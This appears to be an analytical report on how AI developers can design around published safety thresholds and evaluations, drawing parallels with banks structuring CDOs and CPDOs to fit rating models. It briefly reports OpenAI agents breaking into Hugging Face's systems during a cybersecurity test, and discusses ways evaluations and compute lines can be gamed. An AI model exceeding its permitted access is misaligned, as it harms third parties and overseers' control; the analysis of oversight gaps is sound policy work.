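# Developers designing around published AI safety thresholds and evaluation criteria

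## What published thresholds and outside assessments are for

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to apply stricter safeguards. Lawmakers set similar thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model or on a company's revenue. A developer that stays below a threshold avoids the stricter duties, and the developer usually either runs the test that decides this or picks who runs it. Designing around a threshold means arranging the model, the test, the threshold or the choice of assessor so that the lighter duties apply.

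OpenAI faced such a decision over its Astra model in the summer of 2026. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had decided that the model had.

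The evidence OpenAI described came from its own evaluation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

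Crossing the threshold led OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and to extend automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Some of the delay came from a separate two-week halt in training, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, and described the added protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

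OpenAI graded its own model and gave the answer that was worse for the company, though the threshold's wording would have allowed a different one. The expert sessions it described dealt with one browser and one operating system, and a company that wanted to avoid that answer could have argued that two systems are not "many".

### The parts of a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which had set capability thresholds. A framework has a threshold, an evaluation to establish where a model stands relative to it, a safeguard that applies once a model crosses it, and someone who decides.

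OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document on legal requirements and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

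Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 when METR surveyed it, defines "Critical Capability Levels". The company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each level at the minimum ability a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. The levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

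Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (RSP, 2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The research threshold is the closest to being numerical. A model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would also count it as met if AI progressed at twice its earlier pace, making two years' progress in one, and automation was a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at double pace would bring 9 × 9 = 81.

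Anthropic ties its thresholds to safeguards more loosely than OpenAI does. For each threshold, it lists separately what it plans to do and what the whole industry ought to do, and it does not promise to take the industry-wide measures unless others adopt them too. Its staff assess the risks in a periodic Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the directors, are normally told afterwards. The report needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks.

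These policies began as voluntary documents, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but each developer still defines its own capability thresholds.

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training. Engineers commonly estimate this as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against hardware records without testing the model. But the count is only a proxy for danger, since better algorithms produce more capable models with the same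 number of operations. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm that people worry about, but someone has to measure the capability, and the result depends on how well they do it.

### Who tests, and with what access

In internal testing, the developer's staff examine the model, as OpenAI's did with Astra. They have the most access and the least independence. In external testing, an outside organisation tests the model, often for a short time and with the developer's help. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it was unpaid and had ten business days of access. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

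External reviewers examine the developer's evidence and reasoning, and may never use the model itself. Their access varies a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

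For the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Zinner (2026), in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated 1.97 from the private report's figures, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Outsiders cannot retrace the argument because, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Five days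 after that disclosure, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing what it expected of future models.

The RSP requires outside review when a report covers a model above the research threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions. A finding that a model is below the threshold is therefore not guaranteed outside review. This gap did no harm in this case because Anthropic brought in METR before declaring the threshold met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at any time.

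### Ratings, pools and tranches

Finance has a much longer record of products built to suit a published measure. A credit rating is a letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Standard & Poor's, one of the large agencies, uses a scale from AAA, the safest grade, to D, which means default.

Structured finance means pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of mortgages and sells a junior tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $12 million, the junior investors lose everything, the middle investors lose $7 million and the senior investors lose nothing. The senior tranche can earn a AAA rating even if none of the mortgages would deserve one alone. How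 large it can be and still earn that rating depends on the rating agency's estimate of how many borrowers will default at the same time. The seller wants it as large as possible, because investors pay more for AAA.

Investors had reasons to want the grade whatever they thought of the loans. Supervisors cannot examine every security that a bank or an insurer holds, so they used the agencies' grades as a standard of safety. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Later rules also used the grade to set how much capital a bank needed to own the same mortgages. Under the standard method of the 2004 Basel II accord on bank capital, a bank had to hold $1.60 of capital against every $100 of a tranche rated AAA, and $8 if the rating was BBB.

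Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began switching to an issuer-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. The public could see ratings for free, and the agencies depended on the firms whose products they graded.

METR took no fee for its work on Mythos 5.1, so the parallel with AI rests on who chooses the assessor and who controls what the assessor sees, as well as on payment. The products do differ, because a bank can shift the boundary of a tranche by a million dollars on a spreadsheet and check the result before selling anything, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do only after paying to train it.

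### Why publish a line

AI developers and lawmakers have mostly chosen to publish their criteria, partly for predictability. A company that knows what the Critical level involves can build isolated test environments before it needs them, and its customers can foresee a delay. Regulators can also keep criteria secret, as tax authorities do with some of the formulas they use to select returns for audit.

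Publishing a threshold also holds a developer to wording it chose before it knew the result. Because Anthropic's threshold was already in writing, METR could tell the company that its July models had plausibly crossed it. Publication is also meant to allow comparison between firms, but so far it has only partly done so. OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern models that help people with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's corresponding level depends on the resources of the people helped and on the expected harm, so a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's without either company having made a mistake.

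Developers can also learn from the published wording exactly what to avoid. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people have a reason to aim at it. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is good evidence that a model lacks that knowledge, as long as nobody benefits from the score being low.

### Four routes

A developer can change the product, for instance by training with fewer operations or leaving out data on dangerous pathogens, or change the measurement, by choosing easier tests or putting little work into elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Weak elicitation is not always meant to lower the result. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists shortcomings the company acknowledged in October 2024, including evaluations that had not let the model reason step by step or make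 several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities was low.

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, in its words "to better track the threat model of concern". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model is technically below the threshold. A developer can also change the assessor, by going to a more lenient one or by asking several and publishing the most favorable result.

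Each of these acts can be innocent. A company may train a small model because its customers want a cheap one, or rewrite a threshold because the old wording measured the wrong thing. Avoidance is deliberate if the developer would have chosen differently had the line been elsewhere, and a single result seldom shows this. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Testers could reach this result because the model is below the line or because they stopped looking too early. Internal documents are better evidence, as is bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a line.

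Intent is also a poor guide to harm. A developer that removes pathogen data from its training set only to avoid the duties triggered by a threshold may also have made its model safer, which is what the threshold was for. Changes do harm when they lower the measured danger without reducing the actual danger, and an evaluation team that is short of time can make such a change by accident.

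## How financial products were built to fit rating models

A bank designing a AAA tranche could start from the rating agency's definition of AAA, work out how large a loss the tranche had to withstand, and include enough junior claims to absorb that loss. Banks usually did this with a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a security divided into tranches whose payments depend on a pool of bonds, loans or tranches from earlier deals.

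### Working back from the grade

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the arithmetic with two bonds. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each independently has a 10% chance of defaulting. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The chance that both bonds survive is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the junior claim has a 19% chance of failing. The senior claim fails only if both bonds default, so its chance of failing is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, a tenth of each bond's default risk.

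The bank can then pool the junior claim with an identical one from another pair of bonds and again sell a junior and a senior claim. The new senior claim fails only if both old junior claims fail, which happens 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6% of the time. It is safer than the original bonds, although the bank made it entirely from claims riskier than those bonds. Traders call a CDO made from the tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared.

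Tranches divide risk unevenly but do not remove any of it. In the first deal, the two claims' chances of failure add up to 20%, the same total as for the two bonds. The senior claim's 1% chance of failure assumes that the bonds default independently. If they always default together, the senior claim fails 10% of the time, just like a single bond. Between these extremes, the chance that both default is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults. A correlation of 0.2 gives 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 2.8%, almost three times the figure for independent bonds. An analyst who knew each bond's risk exactly could therefore still badly misjudge the senior claim's risk by getting the correlation wrong.

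The logic is the same for a pool of hundreds of loans, but the designer needs a computer. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes the steps that Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed. The arranger, the bank that designs and sells the deal, chose a target grade, and S&P began with the historical default rate of corporate bonds with that grade. For AAA bonds over seven years, that rate was 0.14%. S&P then simulated the pool many times to find a level of defaults that the pool had no more than a 0.14% chance of exceeding. In a typical deal, this was about 41% of the pool. The arranger had to show, with its own simulation of the deal's cash flows, that the AAA tranche would still receive every payment if 41% of the pool defaulted. The arranger could make the tranche smaller or change the loans if the tranche fell short, and could make it larger if it passed easily.

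Octagon Investment Partners V, a $300 million deal from 2003, for example, raised 79% of its money from AAA notes, even though its loans had an average rating of BB−, three steps below the lowest investment grade. The other 21% took losses first. The loans also paid about 2.3 percentage points more interest than the deal paid on its notes, and this surplus further protected the AAA investors.

### What arrangers knew about the model

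S&P simulated the pools with software called the CDO Evaluator. In GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator*, Arnaud de Servigny, S&P's head of quantitative analytics in London, described its three main inputs: each asset's probability of default, the share of the money that investors recover after a default, and the correlation between assets. S&P based the probability of default on the asset's existing rating and on its own records of 9,740 companies between 1981 and 2003. For correlation, it used a Gaussian copula, a standard formula that combines separate default probabilities into a joint one by assuming that company values move together in a bell-curve pattern. S&P set the correlation between two companies' values at 15% if they were in the same sector and 5% otherwise.

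S&P gave this software to arrangers for free. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, arrangers therefore mostly knew, before S&P's rating committee began its review, how a change to a deal would alter the amount of AAA notes it could support. One output, "excess collateral", was the percentage of the assets that the arranger could remove, or had to add, for the deal to only just earn a given grade. There were also ordinary reasons to share such tools. The managers of many CDOs could trade the loans in the pool, and Octagon's manager had to run another S&P program after each trade to confirm that the deal still passed its tests.

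Investors have made stronger accusations in court. Banton Group's *Further Amended Statement of Claim* (2023), filed in Australia for a cash management fund and a city council, alleges that arrangers used the CDO Evaluator to structure and market deals and that S&P knew the software contained errors. The case had not gone to trial by February 2025, when the two sides were still arguing over expert evidence, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *ACN 117 641 004 Pty Ltd (in liq) v S&P Global, Inc* (2025). S&P settled an earlier Australian suit over its CDO ratings on undisclosed terms, according to Reuters' *S&P Settles Landmark Derivatives-Rating Lawsuit in Australia* (2018). Benmelech and Dlugosz downloaded the software's manual from S&P's website, so the evidence that arrangers had the software doesn't depend on either case.

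### Near-identical deals

If arrangers were all designing for the same rating model, their deals should look alike. Benmelech and Dlugosz collected S&P's reports on 531 CDOs backed by corporate loans, issued between 2000 and the autumn of 2007 and worth about $272 billion. About 63% of the deals used one of four combinations of rated tranches. AAA notes made up 71% of the total value, while the loans behind them had an average rating of B+, well below investment grade. In half of the deals, the AAA tranche made up between 68% and 75% of the deal.

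Benmelech and Dlugosz speculate that arrangers used a boilerplate design to get the highest rating at the lowest cost while giving investors what they wanted. Their data suggest that investors' wishes mattered a good deal. The deals also had similar limits on what the pool could hold, such as a cap of around 5% on securities from other structured deals. S&P's model did not penalize a deal for exceeding that cap, so arrangers must have had another reason for it, most likely that investors were used to it. The AAA tranches also had more protection than S&P required, and an arranger trying only to issue more AAA notes would have left a smaller margin. In the arrangers' simulations, the median AAA tranche could survive defaults on 48.5% of the pool, compared with the 40.6% S&P required. The margin for BBB tranches was only about two percentage points.

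### Picking the worst assets within a grade

Arrangers could also gain by choosing what went into the pool. An agency rating a CDO judged the risk of each security in the pool only by its existing rating. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, imagine an arranger choosing between two AA mortgage securities, one at full price and the other at 95% of full price because investors think it riskier. Both count the same towards the CDO's rating, so the arranger has a reason to buy the cheaper one. Building a security whose rating is better than its risk warrants, and profiting from the difference, is called ratings arbitrage.

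The two-bond example illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose the model assigns every bond of a certain grade a 10% chance of default, but the cheap ones actually have a 15% chance. The senior claim then fails 2.25% of the time, when the model predicts 1%. The senior claim made from two junior claims fails 7.7% of the time, when the model predicts 3.6%.

Outsiders could rarely check which assets arrangers had chosen, because most CDOs were private deals. But in January 2008, the hedge fund Pershing Square Capital Management published a list of the assets inside the CDOs that two bond insurers had insured. The fund reportedly stood to gain if those insurers lost value. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer matched the assets of 528 CDOs to a database of about 86,000 securities backed by mortgages, car loans and other debts. They then counted how many notches (steps on the rating scale, such as from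 AAA to AA+) S&P cut from each security's rating between July 2007 and July 2009. The CDOs included "cash" deals, which owned their assets, and "synthetic" deals, which only tracked the performance of named securities through derivatives.

| Where the security appeared | Average notches lost | Extra notches lost, compared with outside securities of the same initial rating | Extra notches lost after all controls |
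|---|---|---|---|
| In no CDO | 3.0 | – | – |
| In cash CDOs only | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| In synthetic CDOs only | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| In both kinds | 9.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

The last column compares securities that were also alike in age, type of loan, interest rate at issue and several features of the companies behind them. These controls remove roughly half of the gap, the part that came from visible choices such as a preference for home-equity loans from 2005 and 2006. A careful buyer could not have spotted the rest from the information in the database. But investors had noticed something, because securities that ended up in cash CDOs had paid 0.90 percentage points above a benchmark rate when they were first sold, compared with 0.58 for those that stayed outside.

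Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also quote an internal email that the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released in 2010. In it, a former head of Goldman Sachs's mortgage department wrote that colleagues had worked hard to make "lemonade from some big old lemons". The remark is evidence that bankers thought the assets were poor, but it doesn't show whether they were exploiting a rating model.

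The data do not show who was fooled. Some buyers may have understood the risk and wanted the high rating anyway, since it reduced the capital they had to hold. Some sellers may not have understood the risk. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer cite work by Cordell and colleagues, who found that the dealers ended up owning many of the most senior tranches themselves and so probably did not know how bad the pools were.

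### An instrument shaped to a model

The Dutch bank ABN Amro invented the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), a product without tranches, in 2006 as a way to bet on credit default swaps. In these contracts, a seller of protection receives a regular premium, called the spread, and pays compensation if a company defaults. A CPDO kept its investors' money in cash and sold protection on two indices of investment-grade companies, for up to 15 times the amount invested. If spreads rose, the contracts it had sold lost value, and the CPDO increased its bets to recover the loss. Once it had enough to cover all its future payments, it stopped taking risk. If its value fell to about 10% of the starting amount, it closed, and the investors lost nearly everything. ABN Amro compared the strategy to a gambler doubling bets after each loss.

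The strategy works if spreads fall soon after they rise. The first notes had a AAA rating from S&P and paid two percentage points above LIBOR, the rate at which banks lent to one another, when AAA companies borrowed at close to LIBOR.

Australian councils that lost money on later versions went to court, and the judgment gives an unusually full account of how a bank fits a product to a rating model. The judge, Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, found that ABN Amro had a good idea of how S&P would model the product, because S&P had rated its earlier products and it had hired two former S&P employees. It knew that a CPDO would earn AAA if it defaulted in fewer than 0.728% of the simulations. It then looked for inputs that would produce this result, and it found some:

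- a long-term average spread of 100 basis points, nearly double the average since the indices began;
- volatility in spreads of 25%, when the actual figure was about 28%;
- a 7% benefit from replacing the contracts every six months, without which the product would have dropped from AAA to below investment grade.

S&P first planned to use a volatility of 35% and a long-term spread of 72 basis points. Either figure, combined with ABN Amro's other inputs, would have kept the CPDO from being rated AAA. ABN Amro told S&P in five written messages that volatility had averaged 15%, about half the true figure, and S&P didn't check. S&P's committee used the 15% but rejected a long-term spread of 100 basis points as too high. It set the spread at 40 basis points for the first year and 80 for the next nine. The CPDO would have failed the test if the committee had kept the spread at 40 for two years,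 and the judge found no rational reason for stopping at one.

Another weakness of S&P's model was that it simulated defaults separately from spreads. Raising spreads should make a stress test harder, because higher spreads normally mean that investors expect more defaults. In the model, however, a higher long-term spread increased the CPDO's premium income without increasing defaults, so the product did better. At least one person at S&P thought that ABN Amro had "gamed" the model, intentionally or not. The simulations also left out the cost of replacing contracts after companies in the index had been downgraded. When potential investors asked about this, ABN Amro decided not to raise it with S&P because it feared opening "a can of worms" and delaying its sales.

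Mondo Visione's *Federal Court of Australia Issues Landmark Judgment Against S&P and ABN Amro* reports that the court held that the AAA ratings on two series of notes were misleading and deceptive and that S&P had made negligent misrepresentations. The judge could not establish how ABN Amro had arrived at the 15% volatility assumption, but found that the bank knew it was unreasonably optimistic and that it improved the rating. The judge reached the same conclusion about the other weaknesses in S&P's modelling, except perhaps the separate simulation of defaults and spreads.

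Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, a paper in the Federal Reserve's research series, measured how much depended on such assumptions. They ran the version of the model that S&P published in 2007, with 25% volatility, starting from the actual spread of 31.6 basis points on March 20, 2007. The spread never rose above 102 basis points in ten million simulated years, but the actual spread reached 144.5 within eleven months. If the model had given such levels any meaningful probability, the notes could not have been investment grade.

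The spreads of late 2007 were similar to those of 2002, during the previous downturn, so allowing for them did not require S&P to predict a financial crisis. But the indices had begun trading only in late 2003 and 2004, so an average "since inception" covered mostly calm years. Other agencies had seen the problem before the crash. In April 2007, DBRS wrote that reasonable models could justify either AAA or BBB, and Fitch wrote that the first CPDOs did not deserve even AA. Neither had rated those first deals, so they may have had commercial reasons to criticize a rival, but they were right that the rating was fragile.

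### Was it simply a mistake about correlation?

A more innocent explanation for the failure of so many AAA securities is that everyone, including the agencies, underestimated how many borrowers would default together. A simulation by Coval and colleagues shows that a small error would be enough. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and set the correlation within each pool at 0.2. They then pooled the middle tranches from all 40 into a CDO-squared, whose own middle tranche earned a AAA rating. Raising the correlation to 0.4 lowered that tranche's rating to the B range, well below investment grade. Raising each bond's chance of default to 7.5% instead lowered it to the BBB range.

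The rating agencies could easily have made errors of this size in good faith. Large-scale lending to subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records) was new, so the agencies had little data on how these loans performed in a downturn. Many of the loans in a pool came from the same places and years. By 2006, more than half of CDOs by value were backed by other structured securities, so they had the same fragile design as the one simulated.

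But a shared mistake about correlation would have affected similar mortgage securities equally, whether or not an arranger later put them into a CDO, so it doesn't explain why the ones in CDOs did worse. It is also a poor explanation for the CPDO. Gordy and Willemann note that because a CPDO had no tranches, analysts regarded it as less vulnerable to correlated defaults than other products with similar ratings, and its AAA rating depended on assumptions about spreads.

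Ratings arbitrage is possible even if nobody misjudges anything. Investors demand extra pay for the risk that a default will come in a recession, when they can least afford it, but a rating does not measure that risk. Wojtowicz's *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* models a pool of 100 bonds with a rating of BBB− and a spread of 112 basis points. About 53 of these pay for the risk of default itself, and 59 are extra pay for bearing that risk. A CDO tranche made from the pool, with the same BBB− rating, should pay 321 basis points, and a BBB− tranche of a CDO-squared should pay 796. A seller who can persuade investors to accept the usual spread for the grade, or slightly more, keeps the difference.

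Researchers disagree about whether sellers of structured securities paid investors too little for the risk. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) compared these securities with bonds that default only in an economic catastrophe, and argued that investors received far too little. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer report that Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang disputed this in 2010 with a model that reproduced the market's prices.

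Misjudged correlation probably explains much of the size of the losses on AAA tranches, and deliberate selection explains part of why the pools were worse than their ratings implied. Modeling errors also affect selection. If an honest error makes a rating model underestimate the risk of some kind of asset, deals made from that asset will look cheap for their rating, and arrangers will make more of them, whether or not they know why.

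### What it would take elsewhere

Designers in another field could build products around a model in the same way only if they knew the model well enough to predict its ratings, were free to choose the inputs, and could find a risk that the model leaves out. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, since ABN Amro worked out most of S&P's method from experience and from former staff. Limiting the inputs may help more. The arrangers of loan CDOs also had S&P's software, but about two-thirds of their deals required a minimum share of senior secured loans, usually around 90%, and a similar proportion limited how much of the pool could depend on one borrower, usually to about 2%. By early 2009, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, downgrades of these deals had fallen mostly on the middle tranches, while many AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs had already collapsed. Corporate loans were also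 better assets than subprime mortgages at the time, so the limits may explain only part of the difference.

A compute threshold for AI models meets all three conditions. Anyone can calculate the compute by multiplication, the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data, and the total leaves out capability gains from better algorithms.

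## Staying below thresholds set in computing power and revenue

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if its abilities warrant them.

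Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that means more than 10²⁵ operations of further training.

California's SB 53 sets one threshold in computing power and another in revenue (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarize its assessments of catastrophic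 risk, and report regularly to the state on risks from using its models internally. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that measured a developer's size by its spending on computation. The legislature then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul on amendments that replaced this measure with tests like California's. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

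| Law | Line | Duties apply from | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | August 2025 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

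SB 53's compute threshold applies to each model as well as to the company. A large frontier developer does not have to give the state a transparency report on a model below 10²⁶ operations, and the law only encourages it to report incidents involving that model. The definition of an incident limits reporting further, because three of the four kinds involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026.

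### What a developer gains by stopping at the line

Suppose a developer would train a model with compute c if there were no law, and c is above the line T. If it stops at T, it gets a weaker model and loses k(ln(c/T))², where k measures how quickly a smaller model loses value. If it crosses, it pays F, which covers compliance work, delay and legal risk. The developer stops at T when the first cost is smaller than the second:

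k(ln(c/T))² < F, or c < T × exp(√(F/k))

For example, if F is $25 million and k is $100 million, then √(F/k) is 0.5 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so every developer that wanted between T and 1.65T stops at T. A developer that wanted 1.2T loses $3.3 million by stopping and saves $25 million. One that wanted 2T would lose $48 million by stopping, so it crosses the threshold and pays the $25 million. If all developers had these costs, unusually many models would be at T, and none would be between T and 1.65T.

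The loss grows with the square of the distance because a developer that has chosen the best size for its model loses very little by making it slightly smaller. Even a small F therefore leads some developers to stop at the threshold. When F is $1 million, developers that wanted up to 1.11T stop there, and when F is $100 million, so do those that wanted up to 2.7T.

Developers have an incentive to stay below the threshold T because their costs jump there. If every developer had to pay the same $25 million regardless of its compute, none would save anything by stopping at T. This is why some proposals call for duties that rise gradually.

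SB 53 probably adds little burden for companies at the frontier, because they had safety frameworks before the law required them. A smaller company without a safety team would have to build one, so companies whose models are just reaching the threshold are more likely to bunch below it.

Fewer companies should try to stay below the revenue line, because each dollar of lost sales costs a company its full profit on that dollar. If crossing the line costs $5 million and a company keeps half of each extra dollar as profit, it would give up at most $10 million in sales to avoid crossing. Only companies that expected revenue between $500 million and $510 million would give up sales, and they could stay below the line more cheaply by moving a contract from December to January. A start-up with billions in investment and no sales is already below the line. According to a California State Assembly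 analysis of the bill, amendments raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million before the law passed.

### How a capable model can stay under a compute line

Better algorithms reduce the number of training operations without reducing the model's ability. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. By the usual formula, its main training run took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A model that used all 671 billion parameters on the same text would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. DeepSeek released the model eight months before the European duties began, and it had good reasons to save computation regardless of the threshold.

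*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer could then match the performance of a model trained at California's compute threshold while staying under the European Union's, which is a tenth as high.

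Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a student from scratch appears to count only the computation used in the student's own training. The EU's count also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but running the teacher to generate that data usually takes much less computation than training it did. The New York bill of June 2025 specifically covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's training cost more than $5 million.

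A developer can also spend more computation when people use the model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. None of this counts towards a training threshold. But it makes every answer more expensive, so a company with many users would pay repeatedly to avoid a cost it could have paid once. Reasoning models have spread for reasons other than avoiding thresholds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with developers' turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

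SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's training compute, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Dividing it between companies might work, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full amount of compute. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the result is, on a literal reading, a frontier model without a frontier developer. Under the European guidelines, the first company would already have duties for the original model, but the second would not become the provider, because it added only 22% of the original compute.

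A company could also offer a service that sends each question to one of three specialized models. If training each model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the three together would take 1.8 × 10²⁶, but none would exceed California's threshold.

Experts disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Some favoured compute thresholds as easy to measure and possible for outsiders to check, while others thought developers could game them and that they would quickly become ineffective. The respondents widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

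### Claude models below California's line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He was responding, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), to data from OpenAI about its own models. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification cited in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

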